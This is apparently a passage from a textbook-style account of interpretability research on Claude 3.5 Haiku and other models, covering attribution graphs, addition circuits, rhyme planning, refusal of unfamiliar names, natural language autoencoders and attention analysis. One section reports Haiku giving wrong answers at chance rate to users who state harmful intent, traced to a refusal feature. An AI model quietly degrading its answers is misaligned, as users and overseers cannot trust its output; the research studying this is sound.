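An intermediate layer solves this problem. A feature can detect the single pair 6 and 9 if p(6) = 1, q(9) = 1, all other values of p and q are 0, and the threshold is 1.5. Only that pair reaches the threshold. Ten ordered pairs of last digits have a sum ending in 5, and a later feature that receives a positive input from each of the ten pair features will be active for exactly those pairs.

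The proof shows that some intermediate step is necessary, but that step need not be a lookup table. For example, one feature could output the sum a + b whenever the sum is at least 5, and another could do so whenever the sum is at least 6. Both obey the constraint, and subtracting the second from the first leaves a signal only when the sum is exactly 5. Ameisen and colleagues found from the CLT features, not the proof, that Haiku's intermediate step consists of stored pairs.

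### What happens when features are suppressed

If the two routes are separate, interfering with one should leave the other mostly intact. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in Haiku itself by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activity and measuring the effect on later features and on the answer.

Suppressing "ends in 6" at the first number also suppressed "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95", but hardly affected "sum ~92". The model then confidently answered 98. This looks like strong confirmation, because 98 has the right tens digit, from the size route, and ends in 8, as if the model had added the 9 to itself.

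By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers, and since this reasoning explains only one of the two answers, its match with 98 may well be a coincidence. Both wrong answers are in the nineties, though, which fits the claim that the model computes the size of the sum by a separate route.

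Suppressing the features for "near 30" and "near 59" weakened the features for the approximate sum but did not affect the last-digit route. When the researchers suppressed "_6 + _9", the model's predictions spread over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if the size route still worked but the last digit was missing. Suppressing "sum = _95" spread the predictions more widely.

Some of these results were almost bound to occur, because the experiments froze the attention patterns and a feature's effect on the next one depends on the same fixed weights that the researchers used to draw the edge. The informative results are those further down the chain, such as the change in the final answer.

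The size of the interventions also limits what they can show. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, which Ameisen and colleagues attribute to the features capturing only part of the mechanism. They used negative values instead, but a negative value for "ends in 6" isn't the same as the absence of a 6, which could be one reason the exact digits are hard to predict.

### Connections that hold for every prompt

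So far the circuit explains one sum, and a separate graph for each of the 10,000 problems would be impractical to read. But the CLT also has connections that don't depend on the prompt. If features s and t are at the same position and no attention head is involved, the weight between them is

V_s→t = e_t·Σ_ℓ d_s→ℓ

with the sum again running over the layers from s up to the one before t. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight, because no single weight in the model corresponds to it.

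Most virtual weights are hard to make sense of. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature that promotes the names of games had some of its strongest connections to features for car design, peptides and television channels. The cause is interference. Millions of directions overlap in the residual stream, so almost every pair of features has some connection. These connections do little harm because the features are rarely active together. For example, one feature that promotes the number 15 also raises the logit of "duty", but "duty" is almost never a plausible next word where 15 is.

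One remedy is to weight each connection by how active the source i tends to be when the target j is active:

TWERA_i→j = V_i→j · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and E is the average over a large body of text. A virtual weight of 8 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if the source has an average activity of 4 when the target is active. With this measure, the games feature connects mainly to features for billiards, sudoku, blackjack and the word "play".

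The measure gives some tiny virtual weights high scores just because two features often occur together, so part of what looks like a connection comes from the text rather than the model. It also misses inhibition when one feature always prevents another from becoming active. The two never occur together, so a connection that may be very important gets a score of 0.

For addition, a simpler remedy was enough. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Most connections among these features made sense and extended the circuit for 36+59 as hoped. The feature "_6 + _9" feeds features for sums that end in 15, 25 and 35, as well as "sum = _95". The feature "add _9" also feeds "_9 + _9" and "_0 + _9", and "sum = _5" receives input from other digit pairs whose sum ends in 5, such as 8 and 7.

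This is better evidence of a general addition circuit than any number of similar-looking graphs, because the connections are the same for every problem. But it covers only direct connections at one position, so it leaves out the information that attention heads move, including the two numbers they bring to the equals sign. Restricting the features worked because researchers could list every two-digit addition problem, and they can't list every possible input for most other language model tasks.

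### Heuristics or waves

Ameisen and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with the bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues had already found neurons that respond to one of the two numbers or to the result, with the same mixture of ranges and last digits. The attribution graph adds the lookup-table features and the order in which everything connects, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest calling the mechanism a "graph of heuristics" instead. The agreement makes both results somewhat more credible, because the two groups studied different models and used different units.

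A rival account starts from how models represent numbers. As Ameisen and colleagues describe it, Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed that the embeddings of whole numbers contain strong periodic patterns at a few frequencies. They found small subspaces that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they kept only the activity in these subspaces, the model retained much of its accuracy at addition.

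They propose that the model adds numbers by adding angles, as on a clock face. On a clock with ten hours, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. On a clock with 100 hours, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 at 212.4. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The 100-hour clock would be enough if the model could read it precisely, but neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart. On the ten-hour clock they are 36 degrees apart, but 85 and 95 share a position. Together, the two clocks identify the answer, much as the two routes in Haiku do.

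In both accounts, the model computes rough and periodic properties of the sum in parallel and combines them at the end, without carrying. The accounts differ in their basic components, which are waves (known as Fourier features) in one and stored patterns in the other. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features play a part, but consider them one piece of a more complex mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that some features, such as those for numbers that start with 9 or 95, can't be described as waves. But they also report that these features have little influence on the answer in their addition graphs, which weakens the objection. They concede that some of the less important, roughly periodic features in their graphs might be side effects of an underlying wave representation, and that CLT features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

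The CLT can't settle whether Haiku adds with a lookup table or by rotating angles, because its training favours the lookup table. The sparsity penalty rewards features that are inactive on most inputs. An entry in a lookup table is inactive on nearly all of them, while a wave is active across much of the number line. If Haiku did add by rotating angles, a CLT might still describe the process as a table of pairs.

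## Recalling a capital, planning a rhyme, declining to answer: three more behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Few language model tasks can be checked as exhaustively as two-digit addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including recalling facts, writing verse and deciding whether to answer a question.

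As with addition, the researchers tested each graph by suppressing or activating groups of features in Haiku itself, and gave most weight to changes in the model's output. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects.

### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin" 98 percent of the time. A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Haiku might do something similar, or it might have memorised the answer from sentences like this one in its training data.

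The graph contains the intermediate step, Texas. Features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate a group of features about Texas. Features for "capital" separately activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. Both groups then raise the logit of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin" features. An edge also runs directly from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features, so the graph supports both the two-step explanation and the direct one.

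The "Texas" supernode consists of features that are narrower than its label suggests. One of them responds to text about law and government in Texas. The researchers grouped it with the others because only the state matters for this prompt.

Suppressing the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features. Haiku then named the capitals of other states, mainly Albany (34 percent) and Sacramento (33 percent). Suppressing the "say a capital" features instead stopped Haiku from naming capitals.

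A stricter test is to replace Texas with another place. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, set the Texas features to minus twice their normal activity and switched on the California features. Haiku answered "Sacramento". They did the same with four other places, using the strengths shown here:

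| Features that replaced Texas | City in the source prompt | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce these answers. The later part of the circuit seems to take whatever place the middle features represent and look up its capital. Places that aren't US states needed a much stronger intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit.

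The Dallas features were still active in these experiments, so the shortcut was available but wasn't enough to keep "Austin" as the answer. This doesn't tell us how much the shortcut normally contributes, because setting the Texas features to a negative value pushes against "Austin" rather than only removing the Texas step.

The graph also doesn't show how the model stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. In their part of a review of the method published on Neuronpedia, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one run. Such a record can show the steps from Dallas to Austin without showing how the model stores facts in general. Earlier studies that Lindsey and colleagues cite found that the two-step route is sometimes missing for other questions, and that models can fail because the second step comes too late in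 the network.

Another puzzle is a late feature that is active when "Austin" is the likely next word but lowers that word's logit. It resembles the negative name movers in GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues found many such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The second prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives its first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". When sampling always picks the most likely token, Haiku's second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

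When Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" back through the graph, they found an important group of features at the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected improvisation, which is possible when a model produces one token at a time. The model would write most of the line without regard to the rhyme, then choose a final word that both rhymed and made sense.

Features at the "it" of "grab it" activate features for words that rhyme with that sound. These rhyme features activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. The candidate word features then feed into "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The candidate word features appear to be the ordinary features for those words, which are also active when the model reads about rabbits or habits.

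The researchers tested this by changing features only at the line break. They kept the second line fixed up to "starving" and recorded how Haiku finished it:

| Change at the line break | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% |
| Suppress both and activate "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14% |
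| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and activate an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% |

Without the rhyme features, Haiku still chose a hungry animal, so the interventions removed the rhyme and left the meaning largely intact. Suppressing the two candidates and activating "green" made "green" more likely only when the researchers intervened at the line break.

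This shows only that activity at the line break affects the last word. To see whether that activity also affects the earlier words in the line, the researchers made a second graph, for the word "like". The "rabbit" features were active there too, and they promoted features for comparisons that end in a noun. With "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku replaced "like a starving rabbit" with "a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme to suit the other candidate.

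The researchers also had Haiku write the whole second line 500 times under each condition. With no intervention, "habit" and "it" each ended 34 percent of the lines and "rabbit" ended 22 percent, so the line they analysed, which ends in "rabbit", is not the typical one. Suppressing "rabbit" reduced its share to 2 percent. Suppressing both candidates and activating "green" made 73 percent of the lines end in "green", such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". The same kind of change had much less effect in the earlier experiment, where "like a starving" was already written, presumably because few sensible phrases begin that way and end in "green".

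Lindsey and colleagues call this planning because the model represents several possible endings in advance, and changing which one is strongest changes the words that lead to it. They also describe it as working backwards from a goal. Both descriptions fit the evidence if "plan" means a word that the model represents early and that influences the text before it. The couplet doesn't show whether Haiku can represent a more complicated plan, such as the outline of an argument.

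The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or Haiku may not always plan. In a separate test on 25 random poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" and report that the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. They may have counted successes a little loosely, since one of the examples they print for "rabbit" ends in "hare". The 70 percent measures how often Haiku uses a planned word that researchers supply. It may plan words less often on its own.

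Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also can't explain why attention heads at later words look back to the line break.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continues with "Pickleball". Batkin is not a known athlete, but such a sentence normally ends with a sport, so the guess is reasonable for a model trained to continue text. When a user asks which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and declines to answer, but it answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why the responses differ.

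In the first trace, features related to sport push Haiku towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them and produces the apology. This group gets part of its input from features that are active whenever a user addresses the assistant, so declining is something like the default. It also gets input from features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default when a name appears.

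On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive. Features for Michael Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. The Michael Jordan features also inhibit the "can't answer" features directly.

This inhibition can be invisible in an ordinary attribution graph. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives these inputs (the numbers are invented):

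| Input | Batkin prompt | Jordan prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A user is addressing the assistant | +3 | +3 |
| Unfamiliar name | +2 | 0 |
| Known answer | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 5 | −1 |
| Resulting activity | 5 | 0 |

On the Jordan prompt, this feature's activity is 0, so all its outgoing edges are 0 too. A graph traced back from "Basketball" will therefore omit both the feature and the −4 that kept it inactive. It will include the path from Michael Jordan to basketball and a more general path from the word "sport" to the names of sports. Both paths contribute to the answer, but neither explains why Haiku answered instead of declining.

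Nearly all of the transcoder's features are inactive on any given prompt, and studying the Jordan prompt alone doesn't show which inactive ones would have changed the answer if they had been active. Researchers can identify these features from the Batkin prompt, where they are active. They can then make a graph for the Jordan prompt that ends at those features instead of at the output. Lindsey and colleagues found the inhibition this way.

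As with activation patching, the choice of prompts determines which features the comparison can reveal. Comparing Jordan with a famous tennis player might identify the features that select the sport, but the "can't answer" features would probably be inactive on both prompts. It is still difficult to find suppressed features without already knowing which prompt to compare, and Nanda and Lindsey list this as an open problem in the Neuronpedia review.

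Interventions supported much of this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan prompt didn't make it decline, although the circuit suggests it might. The interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude they found only part of the mechanism.

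### When the name is familiar but the answer isn't

The same circuit may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model invents an answer. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, Haiku declined.

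None of the "known answer" features the researchers had identified was active on the Batson prompt. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer about Karpathy too. Karpathy's name is familiar to the model, and that seems to have switched off its default of declining, even though it didn't have a correct title. Once Haiku had begun to answer, a famous paper from the right field was a plausible guess.

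This explains one error well, but we can't tell how many hallucinations have the same cause. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model determines whether it has an answer, beyond recognising the name. They see the circuit as a possible basis for a simple form of self-knowledge, but it may only be a guess based on how familiar the subject is.

Haiku can also say it doesn't know the answer to a question that it normally answers correctly. In an informal note from August 2025, Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers told Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied, "I don't know! That sounds like a big math problem for grown-ups." Without this instruction, it correctly gave 3√3.

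In the graph, "preschool student" leads to features for preschool-age children, then to features for playing the part of a child, which promote "I don't know". A feature for problems with no easy solution strengthens this path. That feature is also active when the instruction says "graduate student", but Haiku then answers correctly, so the feature isn't enough to cause a refusal by itself. For the square root of 25, the feature is inactive, and Haiku answers even when the instruction says "preschool student". Activating the feature makes a refusal more likely.

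### Success rate and labour

Lindsey and colleagues selected these three cases from their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Even in the successful cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say their selection is biased by what their tools can detect.

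This selection matters most for claims about how often the model uses a mechanism. The Dallas experiments are strong evidence that Haiku can find a capital by first identifying the state. They are little help in estimating what share of its answers involve intermediate steps, because prompts whose graphs are easy to interpret are more likely to appear in the paper.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a successful graph in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though testing that picture can take longer. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* gives a similar figure, about two hours per prompt for an experienced analyst. Its author, who was not involved in the original work, spent several days annotating features from the Dallas graph by hand, which helped motivate the automated grouping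 method mentioned earlier.

A person who spent two hours on each prompt could analyse about 20 in a 40-hour week. If a quarter of them gave useful results, that would be five circuits, each for one token of output. Lindsey and colleagues still consider this far quicker than starting a new research project for each behaviour. They also argue that the method can reveal mechanisms nobody thought to look for, as it did when their prediction about the couplet turned out to be wrong.

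### Replications in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's weights, so independent checks have to use other models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe free software that builds and tests attribution graphs for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. (Two of the paper's four authors, Lindsey and Ameisen, also worked on the Haiku study, so this is a test on a different model more than an independent replication.)

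They repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. The graph again contained a Texas step. They set the Texas features to minus four times their activity and the California features to ten times theirs. The model's top answer changed from "Austin", at 44 percent, to "Sacramento", at 30 percent, and "Austin" fell to 9 percent.

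Multi-step recall therefore isn't unique to Haiku. The effect in Gemma was much weaker than Haiku's 97 percent despite a stronger intervention, but Gemma also gave "Austin" a much lower probability to begin with.

Hanna and colleagues also gave Gemma the start of a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan. They found separate features for basketball and for Spanish, and suppressing the Spanish ones made the model continue in English. This reproduces another finding from Haiku, that some features represent a concept regardless of language while others determine the output language.

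Rhyme planning was not one of their case studies. The review on Neuronpedia says that several groups have reproduced many of the original findings, but that mechanisms in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. In the same review, Nanda and Lindsey still list as an open question under what circumstances models form plans. Before the 2025 work, one study had found no evidence of planning in small models and tentative signs that larger models look further ahead, so failing to find planning in a model like Gemma would be only weak evidence against the Haiku result.

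Users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the review. That shows the method is easy to run, but not how many of the graphs explain anything. According to the review, many of them contain too many error nodes for anyone to trace the important circuits.

### Wrong answers to users who intend harm

In a case from November 2025, suppression acts through attention, which the graphs described so far can't trace. Anthropic researchers collected 129 two-choice questions that Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about what guessing would give.

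As with Batkin and Jordan, the prompts came in pairs, and comparing them shows where the process changes. In 93 percent of cases, a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, so the information was usually present in the model. But the attention heads that normally select the right option no longer attended to it reliably.

The researchers traced this to a feature that is active when the assistant refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. It interacts with features that detect harm and lowers attention to the options, sometimes more for the correct one. Suppressing this feature restored accuracy to 93 percent. The result fits a disrupted selection process better than a deliberate choice of the wrong answer, which would have pushed accuracy well below 50 percent.

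The account is incomplete, because suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't consistently restore the right answer. The base model, which hadn't yet been trained to be an assistant, scored 100 percent even with the harmful statement. So the behaviour appeared during that later training, although the mechanism may have existed already.

### Predicting which features will change the answer

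In all these experiments, researchers must choose which features to suppress or activate. They usually go by a feature's label, which is based on the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that two features can look alike by these measures but have different effects.

The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to represent "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature was correctly labelled, but it connected mainly to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, which programmers use to specify colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

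To see whether connections help in general, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, a later language model, to rank the features by how likely they were to have this effect. If r is the rank it gave to the right feature among n candidates, the score is

(r − 1) / (n − 1)

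A score of 0 is perfect, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections, ranked by the TWERA measure introduced for addition, helped more than the promoted words did. The best score is still closer to chance than to a perfect one, and ten groups are a small sample. But the result is a reason to be cautious about supernodes, because researchers often group features by the same descriptions that failed to distinguish the two "green" features.

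### Explaining activity in words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid labelling features altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a residual stream vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. If h is the original vector, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt vector, training minimises the average of

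‖h − R(z)‖²

An NLA can describe activity with any text that helps to rebuild it, while a sparse autoencoder is limited to a fixed list of features. The rebuilding objective doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first train both models on summaries of ordinary passages and then penalise the describing model for drifting too far from its starting point. The NLAs they evaluated recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the original vectors.

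Researchers also tried the carrot couplet on Claude Opus 4.6, a later and larger model than Haiku. A describing model, which put the activation vector at the line break into words, mentioned a rabbit and the word "habit". This fits the earlier finding in Haiku, but the describing model could have produced "rabbit" from a vector that contained only information about carrots and light verse, so a causal test was needed.

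The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt a vector from each version and took the difference between the two, Δ. They then added this direction to the real vector at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At a sufficient strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The intervention worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd text, such as a mouse "in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or survive the rebuilding only imperfectly.

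NLAs can also invent details. The description of the couplet mentioned a header, "Foolish poetry!", that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually fit the general theme even when the specifics are false, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Unlike a circuit, an NLA has no edges, so it can suggest that "rabbit" is present at the line break but can't show which earlier features put it there or how it leads to the word "like".

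## Multiple-choice answers and line breaks: behaviours that depend on where the model attends

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this made their graphs essentially useless. One was a longer version of the "Aunt Sally" prompt. Haiku's graph for it runs straight from the earlier "Sally" to the "Sally" logit and leaves out the match with "Aunt".

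Earlier work on induction heads at least suggests what the missing step might be, but there is no such hint for multiple-choice questions. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". If the right answer had been C, the graph would presumably look the same with C in place of B. It doesn't show how the model picked 1945, because the selection took place in the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues looked further and found three features that are active on the correct option and affect the answer, but they could only guess how attention heads used them.

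### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled much of this gap with a method that splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. In each pair, one feature is at the position that attends (the query side) and the other is at the position that receives attention (the key side).

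Let x_q and x_k be the residual stream vectors at the two positions. A sparse autoencoder describes them as sums of features:

x_q = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b + e_q

x_k = Σⱼ a′ⱼvⱼ + b + e_k

where the a's are feature activities, the v's are feature directions, b is a constant and the e's are reconstruction errors. Multiplying out gives

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢa′ⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms that involve b or the errors

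In a given head, the bracket is a fixed number for each pair of features, positive if the pair raises attention and negative if the pair lowers it. All the terms add up to exactly the score.

In a small example with invented numbers, two features are active at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, and two more are active at "1945". The fixed numbers for the four pairs, each made of one feature from each position, are 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.5.

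| Query side | "Correct answer" (activity 3) | "Year" (activity 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Multiple-choice answer needed" (activity 2) | 2 × 3 × 1.0 = 6.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 |
| "Open bracket" (activity 1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × (−0.5) = −1.0 |

The score for "1945" is 6.1. At "1776" and "1865" only the "year" feature is active, so each gets 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. If these were the only three positions, the softmax would give "1945" 99.6 percent of the attention.

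The example also shows a weakness of the method. The −1.0 is the second-largest number in the table, but the "year" feature contributes the same −0.2 at all three positions. Removing it everywhere would leave the attention pattern unchanged, because the pattern depends on how the scores compare, whereas the decomposition explains each score separately. Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions at every position, but someone still has to search them by hand for the comparison that mattered. Franco and Crovella, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, measure the comparison directly, as the difference between a head's score for one token and its average score for all the others.

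The number of pairs is another difficulty. With 100 active features at each position, plus the constant and the error, a single score has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the number of terms, and every head has a separate score for each pair of positions. Researchers rank the terms by size and examine the largest.

They also need to know which heads to examine. Two transcoder features may lie many layers apart, and information can travel between them through any chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, there are 13 ways to cross each layer (through one of the heads or straight along the residual stream), so ten layers allow about 138 billion routes, even before counting the positions a route might visit. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one. The part of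 an edge that attention carries is then a sum with one term per head:

Σₕ aₛaₜ (vₜᵀ W_OVʰ vₛ) Aʰ

Here s is the source feature, t is the target feature and Aʰ is the attention weight of head h between their positions. The terms, called head loadings, identify the heads that carried the edge. The drawback is that the MLPs between the features are nonlinear again, a problem that transcoders had removed. Without transcoders, an edge through an MLP may hold only for the prompt being analysed.

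### How the model selects an option

On the question about the war, a fairly small set of heads carried the information about "B". Their attention scores came largely from "correct answer" features on the key side. These features attracted some attention regardless of the query, through the constant term. They attracted more when the query side had features for a multiple-choice answer. The heads then copied the letter of the option they attended to.

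To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and strengthened them on A or C, only on the key side. They report that Haiku's answer changed in ways that supported the mechanism. This explains why the heads attended to B, but the graph still doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to draw on features for "1945" and for "end of World War 2", and error nodes hide the rest.

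In a later study of Haiku's wrong answers to users who intend harm, Anthropic compared the strength of these interactions with that of 1,000 random pairs of features in one of the heads. The interaction between "correct answer" and the need for a multiple-choice answer was far above the average, and the one between harm detection and refusal was 3.4 standard deviations below it. The refusal feature hardly interacted with "correct answer", so it left the normal matching in place and added a negative term that competed with it.

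*Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this mechanism can't be general. If the options come before the question, the model can't mark the right option while reading it, because information flows only from earlier text to later text. Yet the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 70B answered 91.8 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly in this order, compared with 98.6 percent in the usual order. Nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects on the answer in both orders, and two other combinations of model and task gave the same result.

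The argument about order is sound, so models must have some other way to answer. The evidence from the heads is weaker because, as the post acknowledges, a "correct answer" circuit could use the same heads as another circuit, and the experiment didn't examine which features those heads were matching. When the question comes last, for example, the query could carry the content of the answer and match it against the options. The Llama results therefore limit how far the finding extends, but they don't overturn it for Haiku on a question in the usual order.

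### Names, opposites and yellow bananas

The same method showed that induction in Haiku is less exact than in the two-layer model. The heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt" responded to names in general, and more strongly to the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to alter 3 to 10 percent of the heads. When they froze the attention of the rest, they needed to alter fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads had been compensating, as the backup heads do in GPT-2.

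In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the head made two matches at once. "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" in the query matched the same feature in the key. The mixed pairs contributed little. In a two-by-two table like the one above, the large numbers would lie on the diagonal, so no single direction on each side could describe what this head matched.

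Haiku also correctly answers "grand" when given "the opposite of 'small' is" in French. Earlier graphs showed features for "small" leading to features for "large", but not why the meaning was reversed. Kamath and colleagues traced these edges to a few attention heads whose scores depend on "opposite" features in the query. Suppressing those features made Haiku offer synonyms of "small" instead.

The most surprising case was a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that two groups of attention heads directly check whether the colour fits the object. They found no clear sign that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with "yellow", as one would expect. "Concordance" heads attend from the colour back to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance" heads do so when they don't. Pairing banana with yellow raises the concordance heads'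 attention scores and lowers those of the discordance heads, while pairing it with red has the opposite effect. Suppressing one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature, only in the queries of these heads, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", a feature for numbers five apart, active at "23", interacted with "5", and the heads responded to the match. The model didn't appear to compute 23 first. The eigenvalues of W_QK offer some support that doesn't depend on the features. They tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads, as expected if the first group detects matches and the second detects mismatches. But Kamath and colleagues studied only a few hand-picked prompts, and they don't know which other properties the heads can check.

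### One head with several behaviours, one behaviour across several heads

A label such as "concordance head" describes what a head does on the prompts someone chose to study. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for seeing what heads do on ordinary text. The tool shows the passages where a head attends most strongly, and breaks any chosen attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

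One head was already known to measure the width of a line of text by attending from each line break to the previous one. HeadVis revealed two unrelated behaviours in the same head. The model splits a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It does the same when a long word is split into tokens such as "interpret" and "ability". When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. They also found that the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, which neither the examples nor the feature pairs had shown.

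The head that selects multiple-choice answers was different in that none of the passages that activated it most contained a multiple-choice question. It also helped label the sentiment of sentences and follow a dialogue between two speakers, and its activity formed a single cloud with no clusters. In each case it attended to content that earlier layers had marked as relevant and copied something from it. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they have looked at only a few examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

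Sometimes the attended word is misleading because an earlier head has written unrelated information at its position. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, a head that tends to attend between places that don't belong together attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written Zambian features. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. Luger and colleagues also wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one was in a different country. In 98 percent of them, attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

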